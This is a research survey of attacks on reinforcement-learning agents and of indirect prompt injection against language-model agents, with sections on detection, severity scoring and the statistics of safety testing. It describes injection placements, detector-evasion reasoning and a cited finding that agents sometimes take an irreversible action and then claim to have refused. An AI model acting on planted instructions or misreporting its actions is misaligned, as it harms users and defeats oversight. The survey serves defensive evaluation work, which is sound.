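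The strategically-timed attack had to perturb 80 of 400 steps to do the same damage as the critical point attack to a TORCS driver with seven steering positions. Many of those steps were on a straight stretch, where the driver strongly preferred one action because that action earned a lot of reward. The critical point attack tended to target the corner that followed, where a steering error was more likely to cause a crash.

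With 200 steering angles, a two-step attack means checking 40,000 sequences and a three-step attack 8 million, so this exhaustive way of looking ahead is limited to very short bursts. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it would also select a perturbation that moves a car from the edge of the road back to the middle.

The antagonist attack replaces the hand-written $T$ with a second network, the antagonist, which Sun and colleagues train by reinforcement learning. At each step, the antagonist outputs a number $p$ and a wrong action $a'$. If $p$ is above 0.5 and the cap allows another attack, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes $a'$. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so over millions of practice steps it learns when to attack and which mistake to cause.

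Perturbing three steps was enough in Pong and Breakout. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, it took one step for Hopper, two for balancing a pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah, although the abstract gives the number as fewer than five. The antagonist sees the current state but not how many attacks remain, so it cannot become more selective as it uses up its attacks, which the dynamic programming solution would require.

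### Why the step counts are hard to compare

All of these attacks compute perturbations from a network's gradients, so the attacker needs the victim's weights or a good substitute, and a way to alter observations before they reach the network. Their other requirements vary a lot, so ranking the attacks by the number of steps they perturb would be a mistake.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | Reported result |
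|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing | Score often halved or worse, with every step perturbed |
| Value-guided (Kos and Song) | The network's value estimates | Strong effect with about 120 frames per game of Pong |
| Strategically-timed (Lin and colleagues) | Action preferences at each step | Same loss as the uniform attack with 25% of steps |
| Enchanting (Lin and colleagues) | A video prediction model | Over 70% success within 40 steps in three of five games |
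| Critical point (Sun and colleagues) | A model of the environment and a measure of danger | One step in TORCS, two in Pong and Breakout |
| Antagonist (Sun and colleagues) | Long practice against the victim | Three steps in Pong and Breakout, one to five in MuJoCo |

The counts also cover different amounts of play. Sun and colleagues perturb two steps in Pong to make the player miss one ball, whereas Kos and Song perturb 120 frames over a whole game. A Pong game runs to 21 points, so making the player lose all 21 would take about 42 steps, which is still fewer than 120 but much closer to it than two.

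The strategically-timed attack had very different results in the two papers that tested it. Lin and colleagues needed to perturb 25% of the steps on average to match the uniform attack's total damage. Sun and colleagues, who had a different goal, reran the attack and needed only 9% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, or a minimum of six and five steps. Those figures imply stretches of play of roughly 67 and 111 steps, much shorter than a full game. Steps also vary in duration. In MuJoCo a step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so HalfCheetah's five steps take about 20 milliseconds.

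### The strongest adversary as a learning problem

None of these methods was guaranteed to find the strongest attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed how to define it. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state, chooses a false observation within the allowed distance $\epsilon$ of it, and receives the negative of the victim's reward. This is a Markov decision process, the kind of problem reinforcement learning is designed to solve, and its optimal policy is the strongest adversary for that victim and $\epsilon$.

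One example uses a small grid with a target and some traps. The victim's policy was exactly optimal and involved no neural network. The optimal adversary shifted the victim's observed position by one square, which kept the victim running into a trap indefinitely. So a policy can be fragile even if the network behind it makes no errors, because it relies on each observation being true.

For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary with a standard algorithm, which finds a strong attack but no longer guarantees the optimal one. The simulated robot Ant, which earns reward by moving forwards, scored 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack cut this to 268, so the robot barely moved. The learned adversary made it walk backwards, for a score of −872. The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients but must be able to run the victim many times.

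Zhang and colleagues' method works badly on images, since the adversary has to learn to output thousands of pixel changes. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) divided the task between two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how to shift the victim's action probabilities, and an "actor" computes the image change that pushes them as far as possible in that direction. The director has only a handful of game actions to consider. In Pong, with $\epsilon$ at 0.0002, Zhang and colleagues' method lowered the score only from 21 to 20, while the uniform attack lowered it to −10 and the director and actor to −21, the worst possible result. The director and actor also lowered Ant's score to −2,580, though Zhang and colleagues' method remained stronger on HalfCheetah. Unlike the earlier method, the director and actor need access to the victim's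 network.

The gain over the uniform attack comes from planning. An attacker who prevents the best action at every step may leave the victim in a harmless state, whereas a planner can accept small losses now to steer it into a harmful one. But these adversaries perturb every step, with a limit on the size of each perturbation and no cap $\Gamma$. Much current work uses the same setup. For example, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes a trained defender and trains a network to attack it with perturbations of limited size.

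### Learned attacks with a cap on steps

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) reintroduced the cap on the number of attacks. Their adversary resembles the antagonist, but it also receives as input the number of attacks remaining and the action the victim was about to take. It earns a reward only for causing a collision. During training, an episode ends as soon as the adversary has used its last attack, so that the data does not fill up with steps at which it had no choice to make.

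The attack was tested on simulated cars turning left across traffic at a junction without lights, in episodes of at most 30 steps. The driving agents it targeted were trained with four algorithms.

| Attack | Collision rate | Average perturbed steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–20% | – |
| Random wrong actions, every step | 38–76% | 22–26 |
| Learned, every step | 79–100% | 17–23 |
| Learned, with a cap | 88–98% | 2.0–3.4 |

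The capped adversary caused nearly as many collisions as the one that attacked throughout, and sometimes more, while perturbing about a seventh as many steps. It used about three attacks on average, whether its cap was five or ten. In lighter traffic, it caused collisions in 64–84% of episodes.

Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box because the adversary doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or gradients, but that describes only the part that decides when to attack. The perturbations come from FGSM and a related method, which both need a network's gradients. An attacker without the victim's gradients would have to use those of a substitute network, which Huang and colleagues found less effective.

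A tight cap makes such an adversary hard to train because it rarely finds a successful attack to learn from. In a follow-up, *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) trained an "expert" network to imitate successful attacks from earlier runs, then used it to guide a new adversary. With a cap of four steps, the expert alone caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of attempts to merge from a slip road. With a cap of seven, the figures were 67% and 53%. The merging result suggests that the left turn is an unusually easy target, because the danger is concentrated in the few seconds of crossing. Gradually withdrawing the imperfect expert's guidance during training raised the new adversary's collision rate by over 10% compared with training from scratch.

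*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to walking robots and uses a mask to aim perturbations at vulnerable states, such as certain leg positions.

### When one moment is not enough

In some systems, damage accumulates and no single moment is decisive. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, studied an attacker who jams the radio link to a machine without altering any observations, so that the motors keep following the last command they received. The attacker tries to cause a crash with as few ticks of jamming as possible. They tested the attack on a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone.

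Haroon and colleagues proved a minimum. Let $V$ measure how far the machine is from its balanced state, with a starting value $V_0$ and a crash at $V_{\text{crit}}$. In a linear approximation of the machine's motion, one jammed tick multiplies $V$ by at most $G_1^2$, and $V$ cannot rise while the controller is in charge. A crash therefore needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G_1}$$

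jammed ticks, however the attacker spreads them out. For the pendulum, $G_1$ is 1.22 and the minimum is nine ticks. It is three for the cart and five for the drone. This gives a designer something that the Atari experiments could not: a number of interruptions that the machine should survive at any time, calculated before anyone attacks it.

The best timing here was also different. Under the same approximation, $V$ can grow most when the jamming is one unbroken block, because every pause lets the controller pull the machine back. A trained adversary learned much the same tactic. Against a standard controller, it began jamming on the first tick in every pendulum and cart episode and kept going. It crashed all three machines every time, using about 19 to 23 ticks on average. Evenly spaced jamming failed to crash the pendulum in 97% of episodes.

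*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit in the other direction, on how much harm a short attack can do. It considers an attacker who perturbs the observations of some members of a team for the first $K$ steps and then stops. If one attacked step can add at most $B$ to the expected cost, and costs $t$ steps ahead count for $\gamma^t$, the total added cost is at most

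$$B\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}) = B\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten attacked steps give at most $9.6B$, compared with $100B$ for an attack that never stops. But the formula counts every attacked step at the rate for the worst state, so if one state is catastrophic, $B$ is huge and the bound guarantees little.

Memory also complicates timing. The early Atari players saw only the last few frames, but many newer systems are world-model agents, which learn to predict their environment and carry a memory from step to step. *CIVA* (2026), an attack on such agents, lists "recurrent dilution" as an obstacle, since a false frame is only one of many that feed the memory. The attack perturbs every frame from its start to the end of the episode. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for the same type of agent, raises the opposite possibility, that memory could carry an occasional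 false frame forward and amplify it. The benchmark includes attacks on every $n$th frame to find the lowest frequency that destabilises an agent.

### Are fewer perturbed steps harder to detect?

Lin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all justify attacking fewer steps partly by arguing that it makes detection less likely, but none of them ran a detector to test this. Fan and colleagues report that their capped attack is at least 130% more "efficient" than attacking throughout. However, perturbing fewer steps raises their efficiency score by definition, because the formula multiplies the collision rate by $e^{-0.05k}$, where $k$ is the average number of perturbed steps. Against one victim, attacking every step caused slightly more collisions than the capped attack (98% against 96%) but scored 0.41 instead of 0.85.

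Perturbing fewer steps can make an attack harder to detect. If a detector has a 10% chance of noticing each perturbed step, independently of the others, it will notice a three-step attack 27% of the time and a 20-step attack 88% of the time. But this assumes that every perturbation is equally conspicuous. An attacker who perturbs only three steps needs each one to work, and so may have to use larger changes that are easier to notice. The number of perturbed steps also doesn't matter if the detector cannot notice any of them. Huang and colleagues' faintest changes, for example, would leave no trace in a saved 8-bit image.

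For avoiding detection, consistency over time may matter more than the number of perturbations. *CIVA* defines a stealthy attack as one whose perturbations are smooth from frame to frame and close to the original image, with no requirement that they be few. By that standard, one altered frame between two clean ones could stand out more than a steady distortion. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes attacks that remain undetectable even with a large budget. A detector can only look for departures from what normally happens, so in principle it cannot detect false observations that follow the same statistical pattern as real ones, even when every observation is false.

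Concentrating on critical states also helps the defender to some extent. Suppose a monitor is allowed one false alarm per episode of 1,000 steps. If it checks every step, its false-alarm rate must be 0.1% per step. If it checks only the ten most critical steps, the rate can be 10%, so it can react to much fainter signs. But the monitor may have to identify the critical steps from the same observations that the attacker is altering.

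The clearer advantage of short attacks is speed. The five perturbed steps that brought down HalfCheetah took 20 milliseconds, too little time for a person to intervene. An automatic monitor would have to recognise the first or second false observation and switch to a safe fallback before the rest arrived.

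## Do language-model agents have critical moments that attackers can use?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a language model use software tools. If a user asks it to pay an invoice and book a meeting, it might search the inbox, open an email, check the calendar, create an event and send a payment. Before each step, the model receives the text of the user's request, all its own earlier actions and everything the tools have returned, and it writes the next tool call. The accumulated text is the state, the tool call is the action, and the model is the policy.

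In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instructions as text, and may act on either. Unlike most attacks on game-playing systems, this doesn't require the model's weights or gradients, but the attacker has less control over timing. The text usually has to be in place before the agent reads it, so the attacker controls the timing mostly by choosing which document to put it in.

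### Timing and placement

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack's timing affects its success. They used language models to write 28 simulated software environments and 87 tasks, which take about 16 steps each. They planted an instruction at the earliest point where the agent would read it, at the second-earliest, or at a random one. Earlier injections consistently succeeded more often, and Mou and colleagues recommend stricter checks on an agent's first steps. Success also depended heavily on how the instruction was framed, ranging from 1% to 59% against GPT-5 across six standard framings.

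However, injecting an attack earlier can also mean putting it in a different source. If an agent always opens its inbox first, an experiment can't separate the effect of being early from the effect of being in an email. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested timing separately by rewording the request for one office task so that GPT-5.4 read its four sources in each of the 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in total. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the poisoned source first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it came second, third and fourth. The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear timing effect. But with rates this low, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a single task with four sources is weak evidence about tasks of 16 steps.

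The place mattered more in their main experiment, which covered 30 tasks, 36 places and eight agents. Guo and colleagues kept the wording fixed and counted only injections that the agent actually read. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions in a documentation file 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in a code or data file. The results also depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

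| Injected task (success, %) | README file | To-do file | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file and save the list | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Add a database query with a security hole | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Delete the account file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attackers' instructions in the README were very effective at getting a list of files but useless for deleting the account file. GPT-5.4 was capable of the deletion, since the same instruction succeeded 66% of the time when placed at the end of the user's own request.

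An attacker needs little skill to find a good place for an injection. Against GPT-4o, a standard injection succeeded 38.8% of the time in a random place and 77.1% of the time in the type of place that had worked best on other tasks. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much harder to divert and followed at most 2.6% of the injections in any domain. But those injections all used one fixed wording. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of agents that browse the web, the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, and success against Sonnet 5 rose from 2% to 31%.

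### Attacks spread over many steps

Some attacks have no decisive moment. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 test cases in which the attacker works over several turns and adapts to the agent's responses. In one type, the attacker uses each planted text to request a small step that makes the next one look natural. This succeeded against GPT-4o 80% of the time, compared with 63% for a single planted message. Against GPT-5.1, the figures were 22% and 2%, while Claude 4.5 resisted both versions every time. Part of the gain may come from having more attempts rather than from gradual steering.

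Claude 4.5 did much worse when the attacker was the user and split a forbidden task into tool calls that each looked harmless. These attacks succeeded 73% of the time. They would be hard to detect with a measure that rates one call at a time, as would the drift of the car that moves a centimetre at every step.

### The easiest moment and the costliest moment

An injection enters when the agent reads something and does its damage when the agent changes something. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) shows this pattern in 12,536 synthetic agent runs. Each of the 71,024 steps is labeled as benign, an injection point, hijacked or a failed injection. The injections arrive most often through web pages and emails, and the hijacked steps most often execute commands, forward emails and fill in forms.

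An agent can read planted text several steps before it acts on it. In 900 of the runs, the agent read the text, continued with the user's task, performed one hijacked action and then returned to normal. A simple detector based on surface features caught only 23% of these delayed runs, compared with 88% of the runs in which every later step was hijacked.

AgentDrift can't show when real agents are most vulnerable, because one language model wrote every run to a prescribed pattern, with the injection nearly always at the second or third step. The labels also don't reflect stakes, so a hijacked step that fills in a form gets the same label as one that transfers money.

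A third moment comes between reading and acting, when the agent commits to an action. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a planted instruction, looks up an order, decides to give a refund and then issues it. Shah's method returns to each step, lets the model choose again, runs the task to the end and compares the outcomes. Choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so irrelevant early steps can appear important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still makes a measurable difference. In the example, that step is the decision to give a refund, because a model that chooses again at the later refund call will nearly always make the same call.

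A criticality measure based on the agent's own alternatives would therefore give the refund call a low score, as it did for the confidently wrong driver, even though blocking the call would prevent the whole loss. For a defender who can block calls, the critical state is the one just before an irreversible action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider.

Even without an attacker, errors at steps that change something can make an agent much less likely to complete its task. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional deviation in such a step cut the odds of completing a customer-service task by up to 92% for an airline and 96% for a shop. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to 24%. But the study measured failed tasks, and a failed task may do no lasting harm.

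Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state as well as the tool. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call full credit if another call reverses it, less if the remedy involves some loss, and none for effects outside the system. Some calls get credit only while a condition holds. For example, cancelling a booking might be harmless one day but expensive the next.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a defence for these moments, though against false accusations rather than injections. Users wrongly told agents that their work was faulty, and the agents often damaged it while trying to fix it. A gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. This reduced damaging over-correction by about 72%, although agents still made more false confessions than they did under a written rule about evidence. So a defence can limit the damage at a critical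 moment without preventing the agent from being diverted. The defence has to check the call itself, because agents sometimes take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused (*AgentAbstain*, 2026).

### When the attack success rate ranks agents wrongly

The usual score for these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public competition, divides successful attacks by the number of chats, so every success counts equally. This can mislead. In an invented example, two agents each face 50 attempts to make them save an unwanted note, which costs £10 to clear up, and 50 attempts to make them send £5,000 to the attacker.

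| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted notes | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Payments to the attacker | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 10% |
| Average loss per attempt | £3 | £250.50 |

Agent B looks three times as safe but loses more than 80 times as much. An attacker who knew this would attempt only payments, and the average loss would then be £500 for Agent B and nothing for Agent A. (Fifty failed attempts don't prove that Agent A never pays, since its true rate could still be almost 6%.)

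The ranking of real agents can also depend on which outcomes are counted. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used injections that aim for outcomes close to the user's own task, and separated incorrect outcomes from harmful ones. On a single attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the incorrect outcome 13.7% of the time and Kimi K3 6.2%. For harmful outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rate, 2.1% against 3.5%, although a gap that small could be chance. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only corrupted the agent's answer succeeded about equally often against GPT-5.5 (81%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (86%), but attacks that changed something in an application succeeded 29% and 59% of the time, respectively. The seven agents tested there ranked almost the same on both kinds of attack, so counting every successful attack equally doesn't always produce the wrong order.

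### Weighting failures by severity

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades each run on a 0-to-6 scale by the worst thing the agent did. The grade depends on whether the action was reversible, whether it affected anyone besides the user, and whether it gave someone new access. The top level is for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. In one test, a defence removed dangerous tools such as sending email, and the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. The scale still detected one run in which the agent had contacted the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar event, which the standard check missed because it covered only email.

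Another defence marks outside content so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. It lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but runs at the top two severity levels rose from one to three out of 50. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the successful attacks became more dangerous. Four severe runs are too few to support this. If the defence had no effect on severe outcomes, more than half the time the four would still split three to one or more unevenly.

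The order of the levels is debatable too. Permanently deleting the user's file is level 3, whereas inviting an outsider to a calendar event is level 4, even though the user can cancel the event. Many people would consider the deletion worse. And because the levels are only ranks, averaging them doesn't give an expected loss.

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* measures damage with the Blast Radius Score, which combines the sensitivity of the data, the impact of the action, how far the effects spread and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents with the same 20% attack success rate had scores that differed by a factor of 89. That ratio depends on the weights in the formula, but agents with equal attack success rates can differ widely in damage on any scale that treats a leaked database as much worse than a stray note.

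### Recognising high stakes automatically

Severity scores grade damage after it has happened, so preventing it requires a monitor that detects high stakes while the agent is still running. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model (here Llama-3.3-70B) computes while it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. A developer can run it on every exchange and combine it with slower monitors that need more computation.

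This helps decide which conversations deserve attention, but it doesn't identify the critical step. A conversation about a large payment is high-stakes throughout, but only one call moves the money. Tang and Zhan's *Verify What Matters* (2026), which *TwinCheck* (2026) cites, comes closer by using a limited number of checks where the estimated downstream harm is high.

### Has anyone measured the stakes of each step?

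No study seems to have done for harm in agent runs what Grushin and colleagues did for points in Atari games, though several come close. Shen and colleagues' measure for search agents is based on correct answers rather than harm. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measures how intervening at each step of every run affects task success. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step of a failed run and checks whether the task then succeeds. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a point partway through a run with the chance from the start, over 120 tasks. Shah's method could score harm, since its user supplies the outcome measure, but Shah validated it only on small artificial models with known answers.

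The missing experiment would apply Grushin and colleagues' save-and-replay method to agents, diverting one action instead of substituting random ones and measuring damage instead of lost points. Computing power is probably not the obstacle. ToolHazard's 87 tasks contain about 1,350 steps, so ten runs with the diversion and ten without it at each step would total about 27,000 runs. Owiredu-Ashley's 410 runs cost less than $15. At that price, the experiment would cost about $1,000, or several times that with longer tasks and more expensive models.

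The harder problems are practical. A tester can't repeat a real payment or deletion, so the tools have to be simulations with realistic consequences. Models that run on a provider's servers also don't always produce the same output from the same state. Finally, researchers have no agreed way to compare the harm of a leaked document with that of a deleted one, whereas a lost point in Pong is always worth −1.

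## When do average scores hide catastrophic failures?

Without an agreed scale of harm, most evaluations report an average score, such as accuracy or attack success rate, which gives every test case equal weight. A dangerous system can score well because routine cases dilute a few very harmful ones, because the test is too small to include a very harmful case, or because the score measures something other than harm. These problems need different remedies. For example, giving the harmful cases more weight corrects dilution but doesn't help with a failure that never occurred in the test.

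### Costly cases among routine ones

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, tested 26 language models on tasks that included ten categories of harmful request. Two of the models, MiMo-RL and DeepMath, had similar average attack success rates, 74% and 72%. But their rates were 97% and 53% on requests about self-harm, and 66% and 94% on copyright violations. Someone choosing between them for a service aimed at teenagers couldn't tell from the averages that MiMo-RL did much worse on self-harm. Each category seems to have had only about 35 prompts, but the 44-point gap on self-harm is too large to put down to chance.

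*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would dilute rare, severe failures. Its separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem, since rare catastrophic failures can score the same as more frequent minor ones. The score is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that wipes a database (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks.

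Research on attacks has its own average. Robust accuracy is the share of a test set that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each input by up to a fixed amount. It doesn't show how easily the weakest inputs give way. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for such weak points by planting them:

1. Take the training images that a classifier is already close to getting wrong, up to 1% of the total, and give each one a false label. These are the canaries.
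2. Train a new classifier on the altered data, using adversarial training, in which it practises on perturbed images.
3. For each canary whose false label the classifier has learned, search for a small perturbation that brings back the true label.

With the standard form of adversarial training, the search succeeded for 91% of the learned canaries. An ordinary attack with the same size limit succeeded on 37% of correctly classified test images. Robust accuracy was 51%, compared with 49% for a classifier trained without canaries.

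The contrast between 91% and 37% exaggerates how much robust accuracy misses. Jung and Szyller chose canaries whose classification is easy to flip, and flipping it restores the right answer. Robust accuracy was also unlikely to change much, because it is measured on a separate test set that contains no canaries. Comparing defences is more informative. Three had robust accuracies between 50% and 53%, but their canary recovery rates ranged from 64% to 91%. Defences with similar average scores can therefore differ a lot at their weakest points, although the experiment doesn't show how many natural images are as easy to flip as the canaries.

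Jung and Szyller also audited certified defences, which guarantee that no perturbation below a certain radius can change an image's label. Under one of them, randomised smoothing, the guarantees were much weaker for canaries, with an average radius of 0.06 compared with 0.45 for ordinary images. The guarantees still held, because no perturbation inside a certified radius brought back a canary's true label.

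Scores can also average over types of attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended image classifiers against nine types of perturbation, including colour changes and spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every classifier did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) measured a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading classifiers. Adding another type of perturbation can never raise a worst-case score, so some drop is inevitable, but the size of the drop suggests that resistance to one type of perturbation often fails to carry over to others.

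Even the score against the worst attack type can overstate robustness. Suppose colour changes make a classifier mislabel 40% of images and spatial distortions make it mislabel a different 40%. Its accuracy is 60% against either type alone, but only 20% against an attacker who picks the more effective type for each image.

### Failures that the test never meets

Suppose a system passes all $n$ of its tests, and the tests are independent. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. Since $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$,

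$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million failure-free tests. Navaie cites aviation's design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, though only as an analogy. Demonstrating that rate through failure-free testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

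Drug safety specialists have long used this formula, called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial. The same question applies to AI tests, because if an automatic judge misses half of all harmful answers, the bound doubles to about $6/n$.

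*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule to public test suites for language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so finding no failures puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. The largest suite Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. The table shows how often a test of each size would find no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
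|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

Two policies can therefore look identical under naive sampling even if one fails ten times as often as the other.

Real test suites are usually weaker than their size suggests because many prompts reword the same request and tend to pass or fail together. If prompts come in clusters of $m$ with correlation $\rho$ within each cluster, $n$ prompts are equivalent to roughly $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153, and the upper bound would rise to about 2%. Kaur warns that this formula is only approximate, but any positive correlation makes a misleading clean result more likely.

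Clean results can still be strong evidence about common failures. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean tests reduce the odds that a model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but reduce the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. Most safety tests record only one answer, or a few, per request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they recorded one answer in which the model always chose the most probable next word, and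 10,000 answers with normal randomness. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

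The 74.0% is a share of requests, and a request counts even if the model refused it 9,999 times, so the average rate of harmful answers could still be very low. Whether a low rate is reassuring depends on how many people use the model. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a model that answers a million requests a day will give one harmful answer a day on average.

Errors by the judge could also inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if all 10,000 answers to each request were harmless. If it made mistakes equally often on every model's answers, false alarms could account for at most the 17.9% of requests that it flagged for Olmo, leaving most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% unexplained. But the judge may make more mistakes on answers in one model's style than in another's,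 and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

The rankings also changed with the number of answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when each gave one answer per request. As the number of random answers grew, Llama at first had fewer requests with at least one harmful answer, but after 1,000 answers per request it had more. Both rankings are valid, because a test with few answers mostly detects requests that a model often answers harmfully, while a test with thousands also detects requests that it occasionally answers harmfully.

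Two other papers suggest that far fewer samples are enough, but their results are useful only for common failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and that three answers raised this to 95%. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimated failure probabilities settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, the majority verdict will be "safe", and 50 samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time, so the estimated failure probability will usually settle quickly at zero.

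Sampling many answers to one request also can't make up for testing too few requests. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 versions. Estimating such small probabilities by brute force would take far too many samples, so they used an estimator that needs many fewer.

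### Scores that measure something other than harm

More tests don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Developers of self-driving cars often score a planner by displacement error, the average distance between the path it proposes and the path an expert driver took. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with human judgements in 151 difficult traffic scenes. Annotators judged whether the planner's path posed any threat that the expert's did not. A group of AI agents then sorted the threats into 32 types, and people reviewed the results.

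| Planner | Displacement error over 5 seconds | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 51% | 9% |

The planner with the lowest displacement error had the most threats, and the one with the highest had the fewest. Displacement error ignores direction, so moving half a metre towards a parked lorry counts the same as moving half a metre away from it. Human ratings had a similar weakness, since 40% of the scenes where the planners' paths were rated highest still contained an added threat.

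The complete reversal in ranking is weak evidence, because with only three planners it would happen by chance one time in six, and their displacement errors are close together. For each planner, larger displacements tended to come with more threats, so the score is useful for finding the moments when a planner performs badly. The stronger evidence against using displacement error as a safety score is that the planner closest to the expert still added a threat in 65% of scenes.

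The threat rate is another average that gives a clumsy manoeuvre the same weight as a possible crash. It counts poor-quality driving along with collision risks, which is why the last column is so much lower than the one before it. The labels also depend on who makes them. Three annotators from the project agreed on 79% of scenes, and people outside it were less consistent.

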